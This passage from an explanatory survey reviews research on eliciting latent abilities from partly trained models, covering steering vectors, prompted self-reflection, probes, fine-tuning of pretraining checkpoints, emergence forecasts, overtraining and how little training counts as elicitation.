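Park and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. They left women wearing hats out of the training data, then asked the model for pictures of them. Ordinary prompts failed throughout 2 million training steps, but changing the internal vector began to produce them at around 500,000. In a similar test with smiling women, the path again turned, though the pictures still fell short at the end of training.

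To find out what the early model lacked, the researchers took the module that converts the prompt into an internal vector from the last checkpoint and put it into earlier ones. In some runs, the combined model drew small blue circles from about the time the other interventions began to work. In those runs, the part that draws was ready before the part that interprets the prompt. In other runs the swap failed, as expected if the final model of that run had never learned to respond to the ordinary prompt. The swap helps to diagnose what an early checkpoint lacks, but it uses weights from later training, so it can't be done until that training has taken place.

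These experiments involve two or three properties with two values each, but many real concepts are relations between things, such as an astronaut riding a horse, or have other concepts nested inside them. Park and colleagues also knew in advance which properties to amplify, whereas nobody knows what the equivalent of "more blue" would be for a skill like long division. They found that exaggerated prompts helped Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used image generator, with unusual combinations, but that was a brief demonstration on a finished model.

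### Asking language models for the steps

An early example of this kind of elicitation in language models is chain-of-thought prompting, which leads the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 language tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) recounts that researchers selected 23 of them as BIG-Bench Hard, partly because no model's reported score beat the average human rater's. GPT-3 and PaLM fell short when asked for the answer directly. Park and colleagues point to later work in which chain-of-thought prompting greatly improved scores, and take this as a sign that the models had been competent all along.

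*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the original paper on the method, suggests that it helps most when the model is large, the problem needs several steps, and scores had barely improved with scale. The biggest gain in arithmetic came from the largest PaLM model on GSM8K, which met all three conditions. So a different prompt can bring out an ability even where scores had stayed nearly flat as models grew, although the same prompt does much less for a small model.

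A chain-of-thought prompt gives a model more room to compute, and its worked examples can also demonstrate a method. Some of the tasks were also easier than they looked. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) notes that in a task that involved naming shapes from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever there were three line commands. The paper introduces a harder set of problems because the old ones typically needed only a few steps of reasoning.

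### Self-correction in partly trained models

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, write "Wait" and correct themselves. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described this reflection as emerging through reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, looked for it much earlier, in 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

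The researchers gave each checkpoint a question and a worked solution with a small planted error that led to a wrong answer. They added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. The six sets of questions covered mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and question set, the model recovered from the error at least once.

That test is easy to pass, because one success was enough and the larger of the two mathematics sets had 9,070 items. The researchers also counted every correct answer as reflection, whether or not the model mentioned the error. Better evidence is that accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76. On the GSM8K problems, the correlation was 0.86 for correct answers in which the model explicitly pointed out a mistake, and close to zero for those in which it didn't. Later checkpoints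 therefore identified more errors explicitly. Explicit reflection also began early. The 7-billion-parameter model responded "Wait, we forgot the cow!" to one planted error after 198 billion tokens, about 5% of its pretraining.

To see what the word "Wait," contributed, the researchers compared it with no added text and with the sentence "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," closely followed this formula:

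accuracy = e × a + (1 − e) × b

Accuracy after "Wait," was about ea + (1 − e)b, where e is how often the model explicitly acknowledged an error after "Wait,", a is its accuracy when the prompt stated that there was a mistake, and b is its rate of correct answers without any acknowledgement when nothing was added. If e were 40%, a 50% and b 20%, the formula would give 32%. When the model acknowledged an error, it did about as well as when it was told about the mistake; otherwise, it did about as well as when nothing was added. Later checkpoints acknowledged an error after "Wait," more often. "Wait," contains no mathematics, so whatever the model used to repair the solution came from its pretraining.

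The models may not have been detecting errors. Every worked solution in these tests was wrong, so a model that treated every solution as wrong after the word "Wait," would score just as well as one that had detected the mistake. Later checkpoints are also better at solving the problems from scratch, which would raise their scores even if they got no better at detecting errors.

The models had more trouble correcting their own mistakes. This test used only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered wrongly. The models corrected at least one mistake in 154 of 240 combinations. As pretraining went on, they acknowledged errors more often (correlations of 0.49 to 0.88, depending on the question set), but their accuracy rose less consistently (0.09 to 0.69). On one of the code tests, they began to acknowledge mistakes well before they could fix them. Some question sets had only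 about 50 items, and a second attempt at a hard question will sometimes succeed by luck. The evidence that partly trained models could already fix their own errors is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they could be prompted to acknowledge them.

Longer answers could partly make up for less training. With "Wait," added twice, earlier checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model could solve as many of the altered mathematics problems as later checkpoints, but they needed longer answers to do so.

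### Steering a base model to reconsider

*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied the same behaviour in finished base models. Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected on its work in roughly three (about 0.6%) of its answers to the 500 competition problems in MATH-500.

The researchers first tried to raise this rate with a prompt. They took solutions by a reasoning model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-1.5B, cut each one off just before the word "wait", and gave these partial solutions to the base model, which then reflected in 18.6% of cases. This prompt helps the base model a lot, because it only has to continue a stronger model's reasoning from a point where that model stopped to reconsider. The result shows that the base model can sometimes reflect at the right moment, but not that it could have reached that moment unaided.

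Steering supplies much less. Zhu and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations immediately before a reflection, and again at the same punctuation marks or words where no reflection followed. Subtracting the average of the second group from the average of the first gave a vector v, which they used to change the activations h at one layer:

ĥ = h + α·v·⟨h, v⟩

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations already point along v. If they don't point along v, the formula leaves them unchanged. A positive α therefore strengthens an existing tendency, much as the exaggerated prompts did for the image generators.

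The researchers compared steering with simply adding "wait" when a model finished early:

| Test and base model | No intervention | "Wait" added | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.5% | 29.6% | 36.9% |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8% | 46.0% | 56.8% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.9% | 5.3% | 16.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.7% | 5.0% | 6.8% |
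| GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 14.8% |

On MATH-500, steering helped the 7-billion-parameter model much more than adding "wait" did. The steered answers were also shorter (about 2,700 tokens against 4,000), so the gain didn't come just from writing more. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, the larger model's seemingly dramatic gain amounted to about four problems. Steering made little difference on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

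The vector probably doesn't contain mathematical skill, because one that Zhu and colleagues derived from the science questions improved a reasoning model's MATH-500 score almost as much as one derived from mathematics. But they did use some outside information, since they chose the steering strength on 10% of each test and needed the reasoning model's text to find enough reflections in the base model. Even with steering, Qwen2.5-7B remained far below the 93% that a reasoning model of the same size scored on MATH-500, so more reflection closes only part of that gap.

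### When steering becomes possible

For the small circles, both interventions began to work at the same time, but results in language models have been less consistent. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to steer checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model, towards emotions such as anger. They built each steering vector from pairs of short scenarios that differed in emotion. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although prompts could get the model to express anger earlier. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and with weaker effects.

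If the researchers had tried only steering, they would have dated the model's ability to express anger much too late. She and colleagues argue that steering needs more than the presence of a concept: the model must represent it in a way that one straight direction can separate from other concepts. Steering can also do harm before that point. On four tests of reasoning and reading, it lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it only at later ones. (The weights in this study were not quite untouched, because the researchers first fine-tuned each checkpoint lightly on dialogue so that it would follow instructions.)

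Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, got a very different result with OLMo-3-7B. They made vectors for four character traits by comparing the model's activations when it wrote with each trait and when it wrote with the opposite trait. Vectors taken after 0.22% of pretraining could already steer the model. Results again varied by trait, and the humour vector barely worked even by the end of pretraining.

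The two studies used different models and concepts, and how they steered the models may also matter. The typical size of a model's activations changes a lot during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled each push to match, while She and colleagues used the same multiplier at every checkpoint. Their pushes might have been too weak or too strong at early checkpoints, though neither study tested whether this explains the difference in results.

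The early persona vectors still steered the finished model after all its post-training, even though they pointed in a noticeably different direction from the vectors extracted at the end of pretraining. This shows that something learned very early can last. But it isn't evidence that steering can reveal a trait before prompting can, because each vector was built from coherent examples of the model expressing the trait, which prompting had to produce first.

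### Why readable information is not yet an ability

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is true. Probes are often correct when the model's answers are wrong, which suggests that the model has a hidden ability but does not prove it.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) labeled requests by whether answering them needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world, as booking a flight does. Probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. When asked to state the labels after four examples, the same models got only 54% to 69% right.

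Much of this gap could come from how the test was set up. The probes had learned the labelling scheme from 1,600 examples, while the models had four examples and a written description. Simple classifiers that used only the text of the requests scored 83% to 86% after the same training as the probes. On requests with misleading wording, the probes fell to about 60% and the text classifiers to below 40%, so the activations seem to hold information that is harder to get from the text alone. But Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use that information when they choose a tool, and they say that different prompts or training might let the models state the labels.

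Researchers have standard checks for how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which labels, so researchers also train it on random labels. If it learns those just as easily, its success on the real ones means little. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) adds comparisons with a network that has random weights and with the raw input, since a high score may reflect information already in the question.

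Even information the model itself computed may play no part in its answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a method called amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. How well a probe had read the information was a poor predictor of how much removing it changed the behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a parallel in human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it.

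Probes can miss things as well. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the network that represent the objects changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), when a linear probe (the simplest and most common kind) fails, the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read.

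A successful probe of an early checkpoint is a reason to try an intervention. Zhu and colleagues first found that a base model's activations differed before reflective and non-reflective text. That finding alone didn't establish whether the difference affected the model's output, but they then showed that amplifying it changed the model's answers.

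## Fine-tuning earlier checkpoints

Fine-tuning changes a checkpoint's weights, so it can teach a model a new capability as well as elicit one it already has. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning moves a task's point of emergence towards weaker models. They used this shift to predict when a larger model will begin to succeed at the task with a few-shot prompt.

They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. With few-shot prompts, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored around chance on all four, while the larger models rose above chance before the end of their training. The researchers could therefore make a forecast from the small model alone and check it against the larger ones. (Strictly, three of the small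 checkpoints had already passed the threshold on GSM8K, but they scored below 3%, and always giving the most common answer scores 2.6%.)

### A formula for the moving threshold

The researchers fine-tuned the small checkpoints on random subsets of each task's training data, often only a few hundred examples. They described the resulting scores with this formula:

Perf = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

Perf is the score, L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. B is the floor, roughly the score from guessing. E(D) is the point of emergence after fine-tuning on D examples. The score stays at B while L is above E(D), then rises by A points for each unit that L falls below E(D).

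A second formula, which Snell and colleagues call an emergence law, describes how the threshold moves:

E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

Here the logarithm of D is raised to the power α. The constant k sets the size of the shift, and α sets how it grows with the logarithm of the data. C is the threshold when D is 1, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. The researchers estimated all the constants together from the fine-tuned scores. To forecast the threshold for a model that has not been fine-tuned, they set D to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt.

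As an invented example, suppose k is 0.05, α is 1 and C is 1.8, with natural logarithms. With 5 examples, the threshold is 1.8 + 0.05 × 1.61, or about 1.88. With 5,000 examples, it is 1.8 + 0.05 × 8.52, or about 2.23. A checkpoint with a loss of 2.0 is above the first threshold and below the second, so it fails when prompted with 5 examples and succeeds when fine-tuned on 5,000. If B is 25% and A is 100 points per unit of loss, its score rises from 25% to about 48%. It would start to score above the floor after about 55 examples.

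With these constants, going from 5 examples to 500 moves the threshold as far as going from 500 to 50,000. The shift slows but never stops, so according to the formula, enough data would give even a barely trained model the ability. Fine-tuning on that scale would clearly be teaching the ability rather than eliciting it. The formula describes both with one smooth curve and doesn't show where elicitation turns into teaching.

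### How accurate the forecasts were

On all four tasks, the forecast fell within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the larger models' few-shot scores began to rise. A nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms. When the loss falls by 0.1 nats, the probability the model assigns to the true next token rises by about 10% on average.

Snell and colleagues then withheld the best of the small checkpoints to see how early they could make a successful forecast. They compared the training compute of the most capable model used for the forecast with that of the first model past the threshold.

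| Task | Lead in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure is a little generous because it counts the earliest successful forecast, even though a forecast from somewhat better checkpoints narrowly missed. All four leads are short compared with the thousandfold lead OpenAI reported for GPT-4, but OpenAI was forecasting scores that had already begun to improve, which is much easier.

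The method also had some success in comparing sets of pretraining data. A second OpenLLaMA series differed from the first only in its training text, and its larger models rose above chance on MMLU at a higher loss than those in the first series, measured on a shared sample of web text. The forecasts from the small checkpoints matched this order.

The most ambitious forecast was for APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models solved 0.04% of them on the first try, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. After fine-tuning all three on parts of the training data, the researchers forecast that the ability would emerge at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the largest model. They estimated that reaching that loss would take a LLaMA 2 model with about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no such model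 to test, so the forecast remains unverified.

By that estimate, a further 0.15 nats requires more than four times as many parameters, so a forecast can meet the 0.1-nat standard and still be wrong about model size by a large factor. However, many errors on the four main tasks were well below 0.1 nats.

The differences between random seeds that Zhao and colleagues found are also a problem for forecasts from a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten Pythia models, each trained with a different seed, at each of several sizes. It defined emergence as the first training step at which a model ranked the correct next token above all others. On a simple repetition task, this step varied between seeds, though larger models reached it earlier on average. All ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters,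 but some smaller ones never did. Each test used a single prompt, and a test with thousands of questions may average out some of the randomness. Even so, someone who fits an emergence law to one run can't tell how far the threshold would move in another.

### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or speeds up its formation

Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might bring out an ability the checkpoint already has, or speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced anyway. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also treats this question as unresolved. The forecasts work equally well either way, because they depend only on how the scores change.

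The researchers found that only some interventions move the threshold. Changing the model's weights moved it, even with very few trainable parameters. On MMLU, a prompt with five solved examples was no better than a prompt with none. Prefix tuning, which trains a few vectors placed before the prompt and leaves the weights fixed, improved models that were already past the threshold but did almost nothing for the others.

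This suggests that the early checkpoints needed more than a clear request. However, the prefix was only eight vectors long, and longer prefixes made training unstable. The researchers also did not try prompts with hundreds or thousands of solved examples, which they think might have moved the threshold further.

### Progress that few-shot scores miss

Fine-tuning a series of checkpoints on the same data can show whether pretraining is improving a model while its few-shot score stays flat. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) did this with OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Its few-shot scores on three tasks didn't improve at any stage of pretraining, and changing the number of examples in the prompt didn't help. The tasks were MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), XSum (summarizing news articles) and BoolQ (answering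 yes-or-no questions about a passage).

Fine-tuning on 6,000 MNLI examples raised the score substantially at every checkpoint. Later checkpoints also scored higher after fine-tuning than earlier ones, until the gains levelled off at around step 424,000. Since all the checkpoints received the same amount of fine-tuning, the improvement across checkpoints presumably came from pretraining.

Sun and Dredze conclude that the model was learning something useful for the task and couldn't express it without fine-tuning. That is reasonable, but what the model learned could be less than the skill itself. A later checkpoint may represent the meaning of sentences better and so learn to compare them from fewer examples, even if it couldn't compare them before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on MNLI also improved results on other tests of the same kind of inference, so the models hadn't just learned the quirks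 of one dataset. This doesn't show that they had the skill before fine-tuning, because a newly learned skill could also carry over to other tests.

Results were different for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. OLMo-1B's few-shot score on it rose early in pretraining, and fine-tuning didn't improve it at any checkpoint, even those that still did badly. Sun and Dredze take this to mean that the model already had whatever fine-tuning could have provided. The comparison with MNLI isn't quite fair, though, because they fine-tuned the model on MNLI examples for that task but only on general instruction-following for HellaSwag. Training on HellaSwag questions might have helped the early checkpoints.

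Some of the benefit of fine-tuning came from learning the format. Early checkpoints did much better when the test prompt was laid out like the fine-tuning examples, while later checkpoints did about as well with a plain instruction.

Fine-tuning can also hide or destroy other abilities. After fine-tuning on a classification task, the models' scores on text-generation tasks fell by an average of 61%. A fine-tuned checkpoint may therefore show what a model can do on the chosen task, but it is a poor guide to its other abilities.

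### Training on the test task

Developers may already have trained a base model on material that resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that this makes claims about emergence hard to interpret. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the test during training, such as adding instructions and question-and-answer text to the pretraining data, or choosing data because it raises benchmark scores. They distinguish this from cheating by training on the actual test questions.

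They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same training compute. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. After fine-tuning, they found no significant difference between newer and older models.

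The researchers also fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. This produced a gap much like the one between the new and old models, and training both groups on the task removed this gap too. The result supports their explanation that the newer models had simply had more practice at this kind of task.

Fine-tuning also lowered the threshold for emergence. On MMLU, the older models began to score above chance at about 10²² operations of pretraining compute, roughly what it took to train Pythia-6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the threshold was about 17 times lower, at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the level of Pythia-410M. Scores also became easier to predict. A straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards.

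These results agree with those of Snell and colleagues and extend them to many more model families. But they also point to a weakness in emergence laws. If the threshold depends on how much the pretraining data resembles the test, a forecast from one series of models may fail for the next when the developer changes the data. Snell and colleagues tested models that differed mainly in size and amount of data, and warn that their forecasts may not carry over to models trained in other ways.

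For MMLU, much of what fine-tuning added seems to have been skill at multiple-choice tests. The standard version lists four options and asks for a letter. In the cloze version, the model sees only the question, and the researchers check which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability. On this version, newer models were no longer ahead, and scores improved more smoothly with compute. When the researchers rewrote two cloze tests, HellaSwag and a set of school science questions called ARC, in the style of MMLU, a gap between new and old models appeared where there had been none.

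The older models probably had about as much knowledge as newer ones trained with the same compute, but were worse at using it to choose the letter of a multiple-choice answer. This supports the view that fine-tuning for MMLU teaches the format and elicits knowledge the model already has. The improvement on GSM8K is weaker evidence of a latent ability, because the 600,000 mathematics examples contained about 200 million tokens, which is enough to teach a method.

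Models may also learn to answer different question formats at very different times. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked one model's ability to retrieve facts during pretraining. The model became competent at completing sentences and filling in blanks after 70,000 steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000. It didn't become competent at multiple-choice questions with a negation until step 868,000, and it couldn't reliably judge whether a statement was true until a later stage of training on long documents.

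Format doesn't account for everything, however, because a model that knows a fact and can handle a format may still fail to retrieve the fact in that format. The study also tested whether the model could retrieve facts it already knew in one format in another, by the step at which it should have been able to. It succeeded for 72% of the facts in ordinary multiple-choice questions, but for only 32% in sentence completion.

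### Adding one checkpoint's fine-tuning to another

Instead of training each checkpoint separately, researchers can copy the effect of fine-tuning from one to another. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and add the difference to a different checkpoint of the same model. If m is the original checkpoint, m′ its fine-tuned version and n the other checkpoint, the new weights are

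n + (m′ − m)

The weight change from fine-tuning one checkpoint can be added to a second checkpoint without training the second on the fine-tuning data. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, using five checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Three came from the early, middle and end points of the main pretraining stage, and two from the middle and end of midtraining. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on 220,000 mathematics examples and added the resulting weight change to each of the other four. The table gives the resulting GSM8K scores in per cent.

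| Receiving checkpoint | Unchanged | Change from 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 | Fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | – | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 26.6 | – | 25.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 50.7 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 39.8 | – | 22.6 | 24.0 | 60.4 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 68.6 | – | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| 5 | 65.5 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 70.3 | 77.1 | – | 75.5 |

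The transfer worked best between the last two checkpoints. With the change from checkpoint 4, checkpoint 5 scored 77.1%, slightly more than after its own fine-tuning. Among the first three checkpoints, transfer helped but recovered less than half of the gain from direct fine-tuning. The changes from checkpoints 4 and 5 either had no effect on the earlier ones or made them slightly worse.

Lin and colleagues interpret this as a kind of emergence, in which a model can use weight changes from another version's fine-tuning only when it is already strong enough. This would fit the view that fine-tuning brings out skills built in pretraining, since the same weight change helps only the strong checkpoints. If the weight change contained the whole skill, one might expect it to help the weak checkpoints too.

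But the last two rows show why a failed transfer is poor evidence that an ability is missing. Checkpoint 5 could already solve 65.5% of the problems, and adding the change from checkpoint 1 cut this to 19.6%. The added change interfered with this skill, probably because the weights had moved too far between the two checkpoints for the change to have the same effect. A short distance between checkpoints may therefore matter as much as their strength, and Lin and colleagues also find that transfer works best between models that are close in this sense. When they fine-tuned checkpoint 5 with the change added, it reached 78.6%, above its score from ordinary fine-tuning.

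The largest jump in the table was in the unchanged model, so it did not involve transfer. The model scored 24.4% at checkpoint 3 and 64.5% at checkpoint 4, after only 6,000 steps of midtraining. Direct fine-tuning raised checkpoint 3 to nearly the same score, 60.4%. Ai2's change of training data is a likelier cause of the jump than a capability that emerged suddenly late in training, but someone who plotted only the unchanged checkpoints could mistake one for the other. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe the same problem, which here occurs within a single model.

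Lin and colleagues had more success with released models. Llama 3.0 and 3.1 are successive versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, and each comes as a base model and a model trained to follow instructions. They took the weight change from Llama 3.1's instruction training and added it to the Llama 3.0 base model. The base model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 34.5% to 76.6%, the same score as Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.0. Its GSM8K score rose from 55.6% to 82.8%. The receiving model wasn't trained, but the added weights carry the results of Meta's full post-training, so this isn't light elicitation.

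### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

In the experiments so far, a checkpoint with more pretraining usually did better after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that more pretraining can also make the fine-tuned model worse. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on a dataset of conversations from Anthropic. The base model kept improving until its pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the final checkpoint did worse than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens. It scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks, which put it level with a model that had half as much pretraining. The researchers call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

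Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. To test this, they pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining. At first the benefit of extra pretraining outweighed this damage, but eventually the damage grew faster than the benefit. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) produced the same pattern.

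Springer and colleagues also analysed a simplified linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If σ is the strength of the next feature, d the number of dimensions in the data and γ the size of the noise, then learning that feature changes the expected loss of the noisy network by at least

(2dγ² − σ) · σ

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5 (another invented number). For a strong feature with σ = 2, the formula gives −3, so learning it can still reduce the loss. For a weak feature with σ = 0.2, it gives +0.06, so learning it must increase the loss. A feature learned late adds little to the network but is still one more thing the noise can damage. It is unclear how far this applies to real language models, which aren't linear and don't learn features in such a tidy order.

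Overtraining is less of a threat to emergence laws than it may seem, because it mostly harms abilities other than the one being fine-tuned. When the researchers fine-tuned small models on GSM8K using the best learning rate for that task, longer pretraining made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text but not at GSM8K. On two classification tasks, though, very long pretraining eventually hurt performance on the task itself. The researchers saw no overtraining in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is far less data per parameter than OLMo-1B received, so larger models might still show the effect after longer training.

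The learning rate matters in both stages of training. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each at several learning rates. Among versions that had learned the fine-tuning data equally well, those fine-tuned at higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal representations had moved further from the base model's.

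Rofin and colleagues trace overtraining to the way developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. Lowering it leads the model into a "sharper" region, where the loss rises more steeply when the weights move, so later fine-tuning does more harm. If they are right, the number of pretraining tokens is only part of the cause. Two checkpoints from the same run can then differ both in what they have learned and, because of the learning-rate schedule, in how well they tolerate fine-tuning.

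Longer pretraining can also make fine-tuning results less consistent. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), which examined how much small disturbances during training affect the final model, found that later OLMo checkpoints could be less stable than earlier ones when fine-tuned on GSM8K. A single fine-tuning run per checkpoint, which is all that many of these studies have the compute for, may therefore mislead readers about when an ability appears.

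Some of the harm from overtraining is avoidable. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning of OLMo-1B checkpoints with two gentler methods. One shifts gradually from the pretraining objective to the new one, and the other mixes some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Both reduced the harm and kept good performance on the new task. If a late checkpoint does badly after ordinary fine-tuning, a tester should try one of these methods or a lower learning rate before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

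## How little training is enough, counted in parameters and bits

Some researchers make the training as small as they can to distinguish elicitation from teaching. If a model shows a skill after a weight change too small to contain it, most of the skill was probably there already.

A 16-bit parameter can take 65,536 values, so training one parameter can only choose among 65,536 versions of the model. Training 13 of them allows 2²⁰⁸ versions, but recording the chosen one takes only 208 bits, or 26 bytes. That is enough plain text for "Work it out step by step." but not for an explanation of arithmetic. Anything else the trained model uses must come from the original weights or from parts that the researchers fixed before training.

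The size of the smallest successful update effectively measures how far the base model is from having the skill. To decide whether the update elicited the skill or taught it, we also need to know how many bits the whole skill would take up, and nobody has a good estimate for something like mathematical reasoning. The argument for elicitation is therefore most convincing when the update is tiny.

### Training a handful of parameters

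*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, published in 2025, trained a few randomly chosen parameters and compared the result with full fine-tuning. It measured the share of the performance gap that the small update recovered:

share recovered = (score after small update − score before) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before)

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between a model's score before training and its score after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For example, if a model scores 40% before training and 60% after full fine-tuning, a small update that raises its score to 50% recovers half the gap. The pattern held across kinds of task, model sizes and model families, and also for reasoning models.

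A logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S, fits the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share recovered. In an invented example, a curve over the logarithm of the parameter count that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 would give about 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. Like Snell and colleagues' emergence law, the curve has no step where elicitation stops and teaching begins.

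These figures are upper bounds on the number of parameters needed, because a better choice of parameters might do the same with fewer. The share recovered also doesn't measure the size of the full gain, and recovering 95% of a two-point gain is less impressive than half of a forty-point gain.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much information trained parameters can hold by training LoRA adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens drawn from a set of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence carries 704 bits. Because the tokens are random, the base model's knowledge doesn't help to predict them. Adapters on a small model stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, and the smallest adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5. The amounts were still rising when training stopped, so the true limits may be somewhat higher.

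At 2 bits per parameter, 100 parameters hold 200 bits and 10,000 hold 20,000 bits, or about a page of text. Recovering half the gap with 10 to 100 parameters is therefore better evidence of a latent skill than recovering 95% of it with tens of thousands.

An ordinary LoRA is far larger. Tan and colleagues estimate that a medium-sized one on a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters and could hold 10 megabytes. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that larger adapters memorised more new knowledge, as one would expect if they were storing it. Tan and colleagues also cite work in which LoRA adapters on frozen random networks recovered most of the accuracy of full training. A random network has no skills to elicit, so those adapters must have learned the task. So using LoRA, or changing only a small percentage of the weights, is no evidence of elicitation.

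*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* substantially improved Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's reasoning with the smallest standard LoRA, which had 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model has in total. According to a description from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, such an adapter recovered 73% to 90% of full fine-tuning's performance on reasoning tests with the same model. But 0.03% of 32 billion parameters is still about 10 million, which can store roughly 20 million bits.

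The amount of training data is more telling here. Fine-tuning on only 29 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 recovered much of the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, although they became better at predicting that kind of text. If 29 solutions were enough to teach reasoning, they should have helped the smaller models more. (Larger models may also simply learn more from each example, so this isn't conclusive.)

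### Thirteen parameters and a mathematics test

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, devised a way to make the update even smaller. A standard LoRA can't shrink below a few million parameters in a large model, because it needs new numbers for every layer. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W like this:

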